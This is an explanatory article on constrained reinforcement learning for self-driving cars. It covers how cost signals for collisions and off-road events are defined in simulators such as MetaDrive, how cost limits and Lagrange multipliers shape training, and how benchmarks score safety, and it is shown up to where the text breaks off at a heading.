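# Safety constraints in learned driving: using cost signals for collisions and off-road events

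## How a driving policy learns, and what a cost signal adds

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and a training algorithm changes it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. When the program is learning to drive, some of its errors are crashes, so the designers have to decide how training should account for danger. They can subtract points from the score when the car crashes, or they can count crashes in a second number, the cost signal, and require that number to stay under a limit.

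### The learning loop

Most of the learning takes place in a simulator, a program that models the road, the car and the surrounding traffic in small time steps. Each run, called an episode, ends when the car reaches its destination, time runs out or, in some set-ups, the car crashes.

At each step, the simulator supplies an observation, a list of numbers that describes the car's situation. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, gave their highway car thirty numbers: the relative position and speed of six nearby vehicles (one ahead and one behind in each lane), the car's own speed and heading, and its distance from the two roadsides and from the target lane. The list omits vehicles further away, so an observation usually describes only part of the road's full state.

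The policy is the rule that turns the observation into an action, which here means steering and acceleration. It is normally a neural network, which can be small. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used two hidden layers of 64 units to turn the 259 numbers in the MetaDrive driving simulator's observation into those two controls. Their network outputs a bell curve over possible actions, and during training the program draws an action from it at random. Trial and error depends on this random draw, which makes the car steer a little differently each time, and some of the variations score better than others.

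The reward is the score for a single step, and in driving it mostly measures progress along the route. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trained cars to overtake on a highway and to cross junctions without traffic lights. Their reward was one point per metre travelled in each quarter-second step, plus 30 points for reaching the goal. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. A metre gained 100 steps from now counts for 0.37 of a metre gained at once with Tetteh and Fleming's γ of 0.99, but only 0.08 with the 0.975 that Li and colleagues used.

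A second network, the critic, predicts how much return will follow from the current situation. Training compares this prediction with the actual return. If a gentle swerve brought more return than predicted, the algorithm makes that swerve more probable in similar situations, and less probable if it brought less. Then the car drives again. Tetteh and Fleming typically ran this cycle for a million steps, in batches of 20,000.

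A driving policy crashes and leaves the road many times while it learns. Li and colleagues counted between 739 and 5,513 collisions and off-road events per training run, depending on the algorithm and the traffic scenario. Each run lasted 512,000 steps, and the count left out the first 5,120. At a quarter of a second per step, a run is about 35 hours of driving, so even the run with the fewest events had one roughly every three minutes. This would be intolerable on a public road, but a simulator can reset the car and continue.

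That is the main reason unsafe trial and error mostly happens in simulation. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper that introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym test tasks, Ray, Achiam and Amodei credited simulators with most of reinforcement learning's successes up to then. They also expected that some training would have to move into the real world, because human behaviour is hard to simulate well. Li and colleagues make a similar point about cars in mixed traffic.

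### One episode, step by step

Suppose a car drifts off the road, comes back and hits a cone, all within eight quarter-second steps. The reward is one point per metre. The cost is 1 on any step when the car is off the road or touching an obstacle, and 0 otherwise, following the default in Safety Gym. The numbers are invented.

| Step | What happens | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives in its lane | 2.5 | 0 |
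| 2 | Drives in its lane | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Drifts towards the edge | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Leaves the road | 2.0 | 1 |
| 5 | Travels along the verge | 2.0 | 1 |
| 6 | Returns to the lane | 2.0 | 0 |
| 7 | Drives in its lane | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | Hits a cone | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total | | 17.5 | 3 |

The return is 17.5 and the total cost is 3. (With a discount of 0.99 per step, they would be 16.9 and 2.9.) If the reward instead included a 5-point penalty for every unsafe step, the return would fall to 2.5, the same as for a car that crept two and a half metres along its lane and stopped. The training algorithm could still locate the losses from the individual steps, but nobody could tell from the total how much was progress and how much was damage, as they can when the cost is recorded separately.

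Step 3 has a cost of zero, even though the trouble began with the drift at that step. This is typical of a sparse cost, one that appears only when the event happens. Tetteh and Fleming point out that in common driving benchmarks, a car heading for a barrier gets no direct signal of the hazard until it hits the barrier. Part of the remedy is a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost the way the ordinary critic predicts future reward. After the car has run onto the verge enough times, the cost critic learns to predict cost from situations like step 3.

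The totals also depend on the rules for assigning costs and ending episodes, not just on the driving. Li and colleagues assign a cost of 10 when the car leaves the road and end the episode there. Under their rules, the car above would have stopped at step 4, before reaching the cone, with a return of 9.5 and a cost of 10.

### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical model of the learning loop is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function and a limit. Eitan Altman set out the theory in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In 2019, Ray and colleagues called the framework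 the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies are acceptable in constrained reinforcement learning.

In words, the problem is to find, among all policies whose average total cost per episode is at most d, the one with the highest average return. In symbols:

> maximise over π: E[R(τ)], subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ d

- π is the policy.
- τ is one episode, that is, the whole sequence of states and actions that results when the policy drives.
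- R(τ) is the return, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the reward at step 1.
- C(τ) is the total cost, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ and so on, where c₁ is the cost at step 1.
- E is the expectation, the average over very many episodes. It covers the luck of the traffic, the starting position and the policy's own random draws.
- d is the cost limit.

Some versions discount the costs as well as the rewards, so the limit must be converted to the discounted scale. Li and colleagues convert theirs with a formula that treats the cost as spread evenly over the episode. For their driving tasks, with 240 steps and γ at 0.975, a limit of 0.01 per episode becomes about 0.0017. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) define a CMDP so that it can have several cost functions, each with its own limit. A designer could then allow a little time on the verge but almost no collisions.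 Ray and colleagues instead combine every kind of unsafe contact into a single cost in their experiments.

The mathematics does not determine the cost limit d, so the system's designer has to choose it. Safety Gym reports the costs but does not set a limit. As the problem is stated, a policy also gets no credit for staying well below the limit. If d is 25, a policy with an average cost of 24 and a return of 500 ranks above one with an average cost of 2 and a return of 499.

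### What a limit permits

A cost budget d of 25 is common. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) uses it with episodes of 1,000 steps, a setting that goes back to Ray and colleagues. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, this permits an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5% of the time. Safety Gym's robots move among simulated obstacles, and brushing against a few may not matter. But Tetteh and Fleming use the same budget to train cars in MetaDrive.

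The total cost does not distinguish one long excursion from many brief contacts. Twenty-five consecutive steps on the verge give the same total as 25 separate bumps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore proposes an additional measure, based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.

Li and colleagues set d at 0.01. A collision costs 10 and ends the episode, as does leaving the road or driving on the wrong side, so an episode can contain at most one such event. If p is the share of episodes in which one occurs, the average cost is 10 × p, and keeping it at or below 0.01 means keeping p at or below 0.001. The limit permits one event in 1,000 episodes. (Leaving the planned route also costs 10 but does not end the episode, so the sum is exact only for a car that stays on its route.)

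A cost limit is meaningful only alongside the size of the cost and the rule for ending an episode, so a limit of 0.01 is not necessarily 2,500 times as strict as a limit of 25. For example, if a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, a car that crashes in every episode has an average cost of 1, well within a limit of 25. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* warns of a related effect in training, where a policy may learn to end episodes early and so show a small total cost.

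### Averages and moments

Even a well-chosen d limits only the average cost per episode. If every episode has a cost of 25, the average is 25. If 80 episodes in 100 have no cost and the other 20 have a cost of 125 each, the average is also 25, so the CMDP's constraint does not distinguish between the two policies. The limit still gives passengers a weak guarantee about single episodes. Because cost is never negative, at most one episode in four can have a cost of 100 or more if the average is 25 or less.

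Tetteh and Fleming report how often the cost of a single episode exceeded the limit of 25, and how often it exceeded four times that limit. On a small task in which a car must reach a goal among obstacles, policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a common algorithm for problems with a cost limit, had a cost above 25 in 20.8% of episodes and above 100 in 13.2%. The average cost could still have been within the limit. On their hardest MetaDrive setting, the figures were 39.2% and 31.6%. The average there must have been above 25, because more than a quarter of the episodes had a cost over 100.

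Designers who want to limit more than the average cost can use a different constraint. Gu and colleagues list a probabilistic version, which requires the total cost to stay within its bound in at least a given share of episodes. They contrast all such limits on totals with instantaneous constraints, which apply at each step. A requirement that must hold at every moment is a state-wise constraint. The eight-step episode has a total cost of 3, well within a limit of 25, but it breaks the state-wise rule "never leave the road" at step 4, and nothing the car does afterwards can undo the violation.

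Designers also have to choose which episodes the average should cover. Li and colleagues define d as a limit on training as well as on the finished policy, and Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the average cost over the whole of training. A limit that applies only to the finished policy permits any number of crashes during training, which is acceptable if they all happen in a simulator.

### Three positions

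Researchers and engineers disagree about where the protection against crashes should sit.

One approach limits average cost. In the illustration from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the penalty for each collision, the Lagrange multiplier λ, until the car meets that rate. A second approach puts a fixed penalty inside a single reward, and the designer chooses its size before training. A third uses fixed rules outside the learned objective, which a separate component, such as a safety filter, applies to the policy's output while the car drives.

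A single system can combine a cost signal in training with collision constraints in planning. Fischer and colleagues train their highway policy with a cost signal, then pass the policy's proposed path to a conventional planner, which computes the final steering and acceleration under collision constraints at every step of the plan.

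## Which driving events are counted as costs

A cost limit applies only to events that the cost function detects, so designers have to choose those events before they choose the limit d. They usually start with the cost function that comes with the simulator.

### MetaDrive's default function

Tetteh and Fleming trained their cars in MetaDrive, a simulator that builds road maps from random pieces such as curves, junctions and roundabouts, and fills them with traffic. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) called MetaDrive the most popular benchmark in recent work on safe reinforcement learning for driving, in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*.

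A page of the simulator's documentation, MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, lists four costs of 1.0 each. They are for hitting another vehicle, hitting a person, hitting an object such as a cone, and driving off the road. The page also prints the code that assigns the costs, as it stood in version 0.4.3. At every step, the function does the following:

1. It sets the cost to 0.
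2. If the car is off the road, it sets the cost to the off-road value.
3. If not, and the car has hit a vehicle, it sets the cost to the vehicle value.
4. If neither applies, and the car has hit an object, it sets the cost to the object value.

Each test runs only when the earlier ones find nothing, so the function records at most one event per step. A car that leaves the road and hits a parked van in the same step therefore gets a cost of 1. This matters little while every event has the same cost of 1.0. But if a designer raised the vehicle cost to 10 and left the off-road cost at 1, the same crash would still get a cost of only 1, because the off-road test runs first.

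The list includes a cost for hitting a person, but the printed function has no test for it. If a car stays on the road and hits only a pedestrian, the cost for that step is zero. The default reward function has no such test either. The function that ends episodes does, so the car can still lose the reward it would have earned later. The missing cost test looks like an oversight. The documentation describes the cost for hitting a person as applying "when crashing to other vehicles", the same words it uses for the vehicle cost. MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, which documents a related simulator with sidewalk environments, has the same error.

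How much the gap matters depends on the scene. *MetaDrive* (2021), in which Li, Peng and colleagues introduced the simulator, describes safety tasks with traffic, cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles, but does not mention pedestrians. MetaDrive can also load recorded street traffic, and its documentation calls the cost function for those scenes "almost the same". Anyone who trains a car among pedestrians should print the function from the installed version, which takes a few lines of code, and add the test if it is missing.

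MetaDrive's default cost has also changed. In the 2021 paper, a car received a cost of 1 for every step in which it collided with a vehicle, an obstacle, a sidewalk or a building. Leaving the drivable area reduced the reward but was not listed as a cost. The cost function in version 0.4.3 counts off-road driving as a cost and has no separate tests for sidewalks and buildings. Two studies that use "MetaDrive's default cost" may therefore count different events.

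The total cost of an episode also depends on whether a crash ends it. A crash ends the episode in MetaDrive's ordinary environment, but in SafeMetaDriveEnv, the version for safety research, the car keeps driving after hitting a vehicle or an object. MetaDrive's developers chose this because they found that ending episodes too often made training too hard. A car that scrapes along a barrier for ten steps can therefore accumulate a cost of 10. The documentation makes this exception only for crashes, so driving off the road may still end the episode after a single unit of cost.

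### Different lists on the same simulator

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built *SafeRL-Kit*, a set of tools for comparing safe driving algorithms. In MetaDrive, it assigns a cost of 1 to each step in which the car collides or is out of the road, and 0 to every other step. The team wanted a signal that would carry over to other driving tasks without much tuning, and their stated goal is zero cost at every step.

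*Safe CoR* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also adds 1 to the cost for unsafe events, "such as off-road incidents or collisions". The paper mentions a maximum speed when describing the task but not when describing the cost, so it is unclear whether speeding counts. When the car goes off-road, the simulator puts it back at the start while the step count keeps running, so the car loses its progress and has less time to make it up.

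Hu and colleagues count collisions with vehicles, cones, roadblocks and warning signs as costs, along with departing from the lane. ("Lane" presumably means the whole carriageway, since changing lanes is part of normal driving.) Departing from the lane also takes 5 points off the reward, while a collision affects only the cost.

They compare their method with standard PPO, which has no cost limit and learns from the reward alone. That reward encouraged staying on the road but penalized hitting a cone only through whatever progress the crash lost. PPO's average cost per episode was 15.25, against 1.31 for their method. Part of that gap must come from the constraint, but part may come from PPO having no information about collisions. A PPO policy with a collision penalty in its reward would have been a fairer comparison.

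Hu and colleagues' rules may also have encouraged the car to leave the road, because doing so could add less cost than a collision. One of their comparison algorithms, Exact Penalty Optimization, reached the destination in only 52% of 50 test drives through sharp left turns. Its average cost was 0.58, compared with 3.70 for PPO, which finished every drive. They explain that the car often left its lane to avoid hitting other vehicles. The off-lane deduction comes only when an episode ends, so leaving the lane appears to end the drive at a cost of 1, while a collision could keep adding cost for as long as the contact lasted.

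Speeding counts as a cost in a widely used collection of recorded drives. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published data for "offline" training, in which the algorithm learns from stored drives without controlling a car. Nine of their 38 tasks use MetaDrive, with 9,000 drives in total. The cost in those tasks comes from collisions, driving off the road and exceeding a speed limit. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, name the same three criteria. But *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which uses the same collection, describes the driving tasks as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A reader relying on that description could mistake a policy that drives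 slightly too fast for one that crashes.

Speeding can also produce a more frequent cost signal than collisions, because a car can speed for a whole episode, while most steps contain no collision. Zhang and colleagues built a small test in which a model race car receives a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds 1.5 metres per second. The limit is so easy to reach that a poor algorithm may break it at almost every step. Speeding is easy to learn from because the feedback is immediate. But if speeding and crashes count towards the same total, speeding can make up most of it and obscure the crashes.

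With recorded data, the choice of events is also hard to change later. Liu and colleagues store a cost for every step, and researchers can add a cost for running red lights only if the stored observations include the lights. The stored costs can be wrong. Liu and colleagues supply a filter that relabels some dangerous drives as safe and raises their rewards, so researchers can test how well an algorithm performs despite such errors.

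The table compares these lists with the one that Li, Kooij and Spaan use for their highway and junction tasks.

| Source | Collisions | Leaving the road | Other events in the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Peng and colleagues (MetaDrive, 2021) | Vehicles, obstacles, sidewalks, buildings | In the reward only | None |
| MetaDrive, version 0.4.3 | Vehicles, objects | Yes | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Vehicles, obstacles | Yes | None |
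| Kwon and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Possibly speeding |
| Hu and colleagues | Vehicles, cones, roadblocks, signs | Yes, and in the reward | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Speeding |
| Li, Kooij and Spaan | Yes | Yes | Wrong side, leaving the route |

Suppose a car speeds for 20 steps, runs along the verge for 3 and scrapes a cone for 2. None of these steps overlap, each counted step costs 1, and the episode doesn't end early. The total cost is 2 under the 2021 list and 5 under MetaDrive's later default, or 25 if speeding also counts. Li, Kooij and Spaan would instead end the episode at the first step on the verge, with a cost of 10. The same drive would therefore meet a cost limit of 10 under some lists and exceed it under others.

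### How a simulator decides that a car is off the road

A collision is fairly easy to detect because the simulator's physics engine has to compute when two bodies touch. Whether a car counts as off-road depends on where someone has drawn the edge of the road.

One way to detect off-road events is to compare the car's outline with a map that stores the drivable area as a polygon. The simulator knows the car's position, heading and size, so it can check whether each corner lies inside the polygon. The designer has to decide how much of the car must be outside for the event to count. If a car 1.8 metres wide drifts sideways over the edge, a test that needs only one corner outside counts the event almost immediately, while a test that uses the car's centre counts it only once 0.9 metres of the car is over the edge. The same small wobble could therefore be an off-road event in one study and normal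 driving in another. The map's author also has to decide whether the drivable area includes hard shoulders, parking bays and driveways.

Another method measures the car's distance from a reference path. MetaDrive uses it for recorded traffic in its ScenarioEnv environment, where the reference is the path the original vehicle took. If the car is more than 4 metres from that path, MetaDrive treats it as off the road and ends the episode. The method doesn't need a reliable map of the road's edge, but a fixed distance fits some roads badly. With lanes 3.5 metres wide, a car that moves two lanes over is 7 metres from the path, so it counts as off the road while still on the road. On a narrow street where the original driver kept 2 metres from the kerb, a car's centre could be almost 2 metres beyond the kerb without being counted as off the road.

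Both methods have trouble when good driving means leaving the usual path. Suppose a lorry has stopped in the only lane on the car's side. A human driver would wait for a gap and go round. If the map's polygon covers both sides of the road, this manoeuvre has no off-road cost, although it would break a rule against driving on the wrong side. With the reference path, the car might have to move 3.5 metres to reach the other lane and a little further to clear the lorry's mirrors, which takes it past the 4-metre limit. If the only way round is over the verge and the map excludes the verge, the car incurs a cost for every step there but none for waiting behind the lorry for the rest of the episode.

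An ambulance raises a similar problem. A driver who pulls onto the verge to let it through is doing the right thing, but a strict map test assigns a cost for every time step on the grass. Using the reference path instead avoids this cost only if the recording contains the ambulance and the original driver also pulled over. The path then runs onto the verge, and a car that follows it has no off-road cost.

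Designers can reduce these problems by including the shoulder in the drivable area or by allowing the car a few time steps outside it. With either change, some careless driving also isn't counted as a cost, because the test depends only on where the car is, not why it went there.

### From events to a benchmark score

Training needs a cost for each step, but benchmark designers have to rank finished policies, so they must also decide how to combine safety and progress. The simplest option is to report the two separately. Li, Peng and colleagues report the shares of episodes in which the car arrives, crashes, and breaks a traffic rule. They count only driving off the road as breaking a rule. Hu and colleagues report the share of successful drives alongside the average cost. Because they report both, readers can see that Exact Penalty Optimization had a low cost in sharp left turns but left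 many drives unfinished.

Kwon and colleagues score a drive as its reward minus five times its cost, so more progress can make up for damage. For example, a hypothetical drive with a reward of 300 and two steps of collision scores 290, while a drive with a reward of 200 and no cost scores 200.

Multiplication makes that trade much harder. If the score is progress times a safety factor, and a collision sets the factor to 0.5, the first drive scores 150, which is less than the clean drive. If a collision sets the factor to zero, the drive scores zero regardless of progress. Several established driving benchmarks use multiplication. The CARLA Leaderboard, which tests cars on long simulated routes, multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions, including collisions and running red lights. nuPlan and NAVSIM, two benchmarks built on recorded city driving, multiply the rest of the score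 by factors for collisions and for staying in the drivable area. Both count only collisions that were the tested car's fault, so a stationary car does not lose points when another vehicle hits it from behind. Waymax, a simulator from the robotaxi company Waymo, reports collisions and off-road driving as separate measures.

Multiplication suits a final ranking better than training. Once the factor is zero, a drive with a light scrape scores the same as one with a serious crash, so a policy trained on that score would not learn to prefer the scrape. Subtracting a cost preserves the difference if the cost function assigns a higher cost to the crash.

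A benchmark can also leave collisions out of its scoring formula. SMARTS, a simulator for traffic with many interacting vehicles, has separate measures for collisions, off-road driving, wrong-way driving and speeding. One of the formulas in its 2023 driving benchmark leaves out collisions and off-road driving, and uses speeding, wrong-way driving, comfort, distance from the lane centre, the number of steps, and the distance left to the destination. A crash can still lower the score if it stops the car short of its destination, but the score alone doesn't distinguish a crash from any other unfinished drive.

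### What collision and off-road counts leave out

If only collisions and off-road events count as costs, a car that passes a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare has a cost of zero, the same as one that leaves two metres. A cost critic can learn to recognise such situations, but only after some of them have ended in crashes. Hu and colleagues add a second constraint that lets the car learn from close calls before a collision happens. They mark a state as unsafe according to rules about speed, heading and time to collision, which is the number of seconds before two vehicles would collide if neither changed course or speed. A network then learns to judge whether the next five steps will avoid unsafe states, and training penalises the policy when they do not.

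The counts also reflect severity poorly. MetaDrive's cost function assigns 1.0 both to nudging a cone and to hitting a car head-on at 80 kilometres per hour. If the episode continues after a crash, the total cost depends on how long the contact lasts. A slow scrape along a barrier may therefore receive a total of 10, compared with 1 for a violent impact that throws the cars apart in a single step.

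The cost function records only whether contact occurred, not who was at fault. In roundabouts, Hu and colleagues' method had a higher average cost than Exact Penalty Optimization (0.88 against 0.60), although it finished 94% of its drives and Exact Penalty Optimization finished 72%. They attribute the extra cost to caution, because their car waited to give way and the unsophisticated simulated traffic collided with it. A policy trained on such collisions might well learn to associate giving way with danger. Recorded traffic can make this worse. In Li, Peng and colleagues' replay mode, the other vehicles follow their original paths whatever the tested car does, so a car that brakes earlier than the original driver did may be hit from behind.

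Some dangerous driving involves no contact. None of the cost lists in the table includes running a red light, even though MetaDrive can simulate traffic lights. A car that crosses an empty junction on red has a cost of zero and earns its usual reward for progress. So does a car that overtakes a school bus while children are getting off, as long as it hits nobody. A car could also drive over a fire hose or block a fire engine and have a cost of zero, because it stayed on the road and touched nothing that the cost function checks for.

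Designers can add a test for each of these. The red light is the easiest because the simulator already has the light and its colour. For the school bus, designers first have to add a bus to the simulation, with a stop signal that switches on and off and children who may step into the road. The observation also has to include the signal so that the policy can learn to stop for it.

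## The case for a limit on cost

A designer can usually say how often a car may crash before the project becomes unacceptable. Accident records for human drivers provide a starting figure that insurers, officials and colleagues can all understand and debate. Deciding how many metres of progress should offset one crash is much harder, but a designer who puts a crash penalty into the reward has to choose that number, because the reward mostly measures progress.

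Kamran, Simão and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics* that constrained reinforcement learning automates the trade-off between risk and utility, and so takes much of the burden off the designer. They also argue that a reward engineered for one traffic environment may no longer produce the best behaviour when other drivers act differently.

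Another advantage of a CMDP is that it allows a clear separation between reward and safety, as Fischer, Steiner and colleagues note. A designer can then change the reward, for example by adding a term for comfort, without changing what the limit permits.

### Three ways to make a trip

Suppose a car can drive fast, drive slowly or stay parked on a trip. A crash has a cost of 1 and a trip has at most one crash, so the average cost equals the crash rate. The numbers are invented, and the returns are the same in both kinds of traffic to keep the arithmetic simple.

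| Behaviour | Return per trip | Crash rate in light traffic | Crash rate in dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 2% | 5% |
| Slow | 80 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In light traffic, with a penalty P for each crash, fast driving scores 100 − 0.02P on average, slow driving scores 80 − 0.001P, and parking scores 0. Fast driving scores highest when P is below about 1,053 (20 ÷ 0.019), parking scores highest when P is above 80,000 (80 ÷ 0.001), and slow driving scores highest in between. The lower threshold makes a crash as bad as losing ten and a half fast trips, and the upper one makes it as bad as losing 800. A designer would struggle to defend any particular number in that range, but in light traffic the choice hardly matters, because they all produce slow driving.

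In dense traffic, the size of the penalty matters. With a penalty of 2,000, fast driving scores 0 and slow driving scores 60, so the car drives slowly and crashes on 1% of its trips, ten times as often as in light traffic. With a penalty of 10,000, slow driving scores −20, so the car stays parked. Both penalties produced identical driving in light traffic, so the designer could not have predicted from tests there which of the two problems would occur.

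Suppose the designer replaces the penalty with a limit of 0.5%, so that d is 0.005. In light traffic, slow driving stays well under the limit, so the car can drive fast on some trips. If x is the share of fast trips, the limit requires 0.02x + 0.001(1 − x) ≤ 0.005, so x can be at most about 21%. The average return is then 84.2. In dense traffic, even slow driving breaks the limit. The car does best by driving slowly on half its trips and staying parked for the other half, for an average return of 40.

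Each of these solutions implies a trade-off between return and crashes. In light traffic, replacing fast trips with slow ones lowers return by 20 points and avoids 0.019 crashes per trip, or about 1,053 points for each crash avoided. In dense traffic, replacing slow trips with parking lowers return by 80 points and avoids 0.01 crashes per trip, or 8,000 points for each crash avoided. The return given up per crash avoided is more than seven times higher in dense traffic. The designer didn't have to work out either figure or even know that the trade-off had changed.

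The same thing happens when the reward changes. If the designer doubles the points for progress, fast driving in light traffic returns 200 and slow driving 160. A penalty of 2,000 per crash, which used to produce slow driving, now leaves fast driving with a score of 160 and slow driving with 158. The car therefore learns to drive fast, and its crash rate rises from 0.1% to 2%. A crash-rate limit of 0.5% would still allow at most one crash in 200 trips on average, because it doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

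The advantage grows when there are several kinds of unsafe event. A larger penalty for collisions may make the car swerve off the road more often, so the designer may have to retune the collision and off-road penalties together. With a separate limit for each cost, the designer can specify the two acceptable rates and let training set the penalty weights. If no policy can satisfy both limits, however, no pair of weights will help.

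### What the limit does not settle

The limit means the same thing when traffic changes, but the policy has to be trained in the new traffic to stay within it. A car that learned the 21% mix in light traffic and then drove the same way in dense traffic would crash on about 1.8% of its trips, more than three times the limit. The designer doesn't have to find a new penalty, but still has to notice that the traffic has changed and retrain the policy.

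It is also unclear whether the designer should want the crash rate to stay fixed. A penalty sets how much return the system will give up to avoid a crash, and the crash rate varies with conditions. A limit fixes the crash rate, so the return given up to avoid a crash varies instead. In dense traffic, the 0.5% limit halves the service, which is the correct result if the designer has good reason to regard a higher rate as unacceptable. But a limit is easier to state than a penalty, and the designer may state one without knowing how much service will be lost. A designer who chose 0.5% because it looked easy to meet in light traffic might well choose differently after seeing a return of 40.

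In the example, a limit of zero leaves parking as the only option, because even slow driving in light traffic has a crash rate of 0.1%. Gu and colleagues warn that a cost bound of zero can lead to very poor rewards. Zhang and colleagues state a goal of zero cost at every step, but they gave most of their algorithms a limit of 0.1 on the discounted total cost.

### A car that mixes its behaviour

Under the best policy in the example, about one passenger in five in light traffic, chosen at random, gets a trip with twenty times the crash risk of the others. In dense traffic, the car refuses half its trips at random. This strange behaviour is a fair objection to a limit on average cost. It isn't specific to these numbers, because the best solution to a CMDP often randomises, although with one constraint a mix of two non-random policies is enough.

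Much of the strangeness comes from giving the car only three options, when a real car can drive at any speed in between. If a medium speed returned 90 with a crash rate of 0.5%, it would beat the mix's 84.2, and the car would drive at that speed. The mix is best only when the speeds in between return less than it does at the same crash rate, as a medium speed that returned 83 would.

Some driving decisions do seem to have poor options in between. A car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic can go or wait, and going halfway is worse than either. The car still doesn't need to choose at random. It can accept every gap longer than some number of seconds and refuse the rest, and a small change in that number makes a small change in the crash rate. Where situations differ in risk, the car does better to go in the safer ones than to go at random.

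A designer can also rule out the lottery and use the best single behaviour that meets the limit. In light traffic that means always driving slowly, which lowers the return from 84.2 to 80. In dense traffic it means always parking, which lowers the return from 40 to 0. Most designers would accept the loss in light traffic, but in dense traffic they would have to find a better behaviour, choose which trips to refuse for a sensible reason such as the weather, or reconsider the limit.

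Many driving policies couldn't carry out the lottery, because they make a small random draw at every time step rather than choosing "fast" or "slow" once at the start of a trip. Instead, the policy tends to switch back and forth between the two during training, as the standard method for solving a CMDP shows.

### The Lagrangian method

Since each limit implies a price, a training algorithm can search for the price while the policy learns. This is the Lagrangian method. It replaces the constrained problem with a single expression:

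> L(π, λ) = E[R(τ)] − λ × (E[C(τ)] − d)

Here λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the number of reward points subtracted for each unit of cost. The algorithm adjusts the policy π to maximize L and adjusts λ, which can't go below zero, to minimize it. When the average cost is above d, the expression in brackets is positive, so raising λ lowers L. When the average cost is below d, the algorithm lowers L by reducing λ instead. The two adjustments balance when the average cost equals d, or when it is below d and λ is zero because the limit makes no difference.

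In practice, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The current policy drives a batch of episodes, and the simulator records the reward and the cost at each step.
2. The algorithm estimates the average cost per episode, Ĉ, from the batch.
3. It updates the price with the formula λ ← max(0, λ + η × (Ĉ − d)), where η is a step size that the designer chooses.
4. It updates the policy as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with reward minus λ times cost in place of the reward.

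PPO-Lagrangian applies this loop to the standard algorithm PPO. Zhang and colleagues use a version that also learns from stored steps from earlier policies. It estimates cost from the cost critic's predictions, so it can update λ without waiting for a new batch of complete episodes.

The three-behaviour example shows how the loop works in light traffic, with a limit of 0.005, batches of 1,000 trips and a step size of 50,000. The step size is large only because the costs are small fractions and λ has to reach about 1,000. Suppose λ starts at zero, the car starts by driving fast, and each policy update switches the car completely to the behaviour that scores best.

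In round one, the car crashes 20 times, so Ĉ is 0.020. The penalty weight becomes 0 + 50,000 × (0.020 − 0.005) = 750. With that weight, fast driving scores 100 − 750 × 0.020 = 85, and slow driving scores 80 − 750 × 0.001 = 79.25. Fast driving still scores higher, so the car keeps driving fast.

In round two, the car crashes another 20 times. The crash penalty rises by another 750, to 1,500. Fast driving now scores 70 and slow driving 78.5, so the car switches to driving slowly. The table continues the calculation.

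| Round | Behaviour | Crashes in 1,000 trips | λ after the update | Fast driving's score | Slow driving's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | 20 | 750 | 85.0 | 79.3 |
| 2 | Fast | 20 | 1,500 | 70.0 | 78.5 |
| 3 | Slow | 1 | 1,300 | 74.0 | 78.7 |
| 4 | Slow | 1 | 1,100 | 78.0 | 78.9 |
| 5 | Slow | 1 | 900 | 82.0 | 79.1 |
| 6 | Fast | 20 | 1,650 | 67.0 | 78.4 |

The crash penalty never settles, because it climbs past 1,053, drifts back down while the car drives slowly, and jumps again as soon as the car returns to driving fast. Over many rounds, the car drives fast about 21% of the time, as in the ideal mix, and its average crash rate over all of training approaches 0.5%. But if the designer stops training after round five and keeps the newest policy, the car will crash on 2% of its trips. How well trained policies keep their limits in practice is a separate question that has to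 be tested by experiment.

A real policy changes gradually, so the swings are usually smoother than this. They are also smaller when λ changes slowly. Zhang and colleagues point out that the policy has to change faster than the multiplier λ, so that it can adapt to each value of λ before λ changes again. They set the policy's learning rate to 0.0003 and the multiplier's to 0.00001, which is thirty times smaller. The drawback is that their multiplier starts at zero and rises slowly, so early in training the policy learns almost as if crashes carried no penalty.

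### Why the price overshoots

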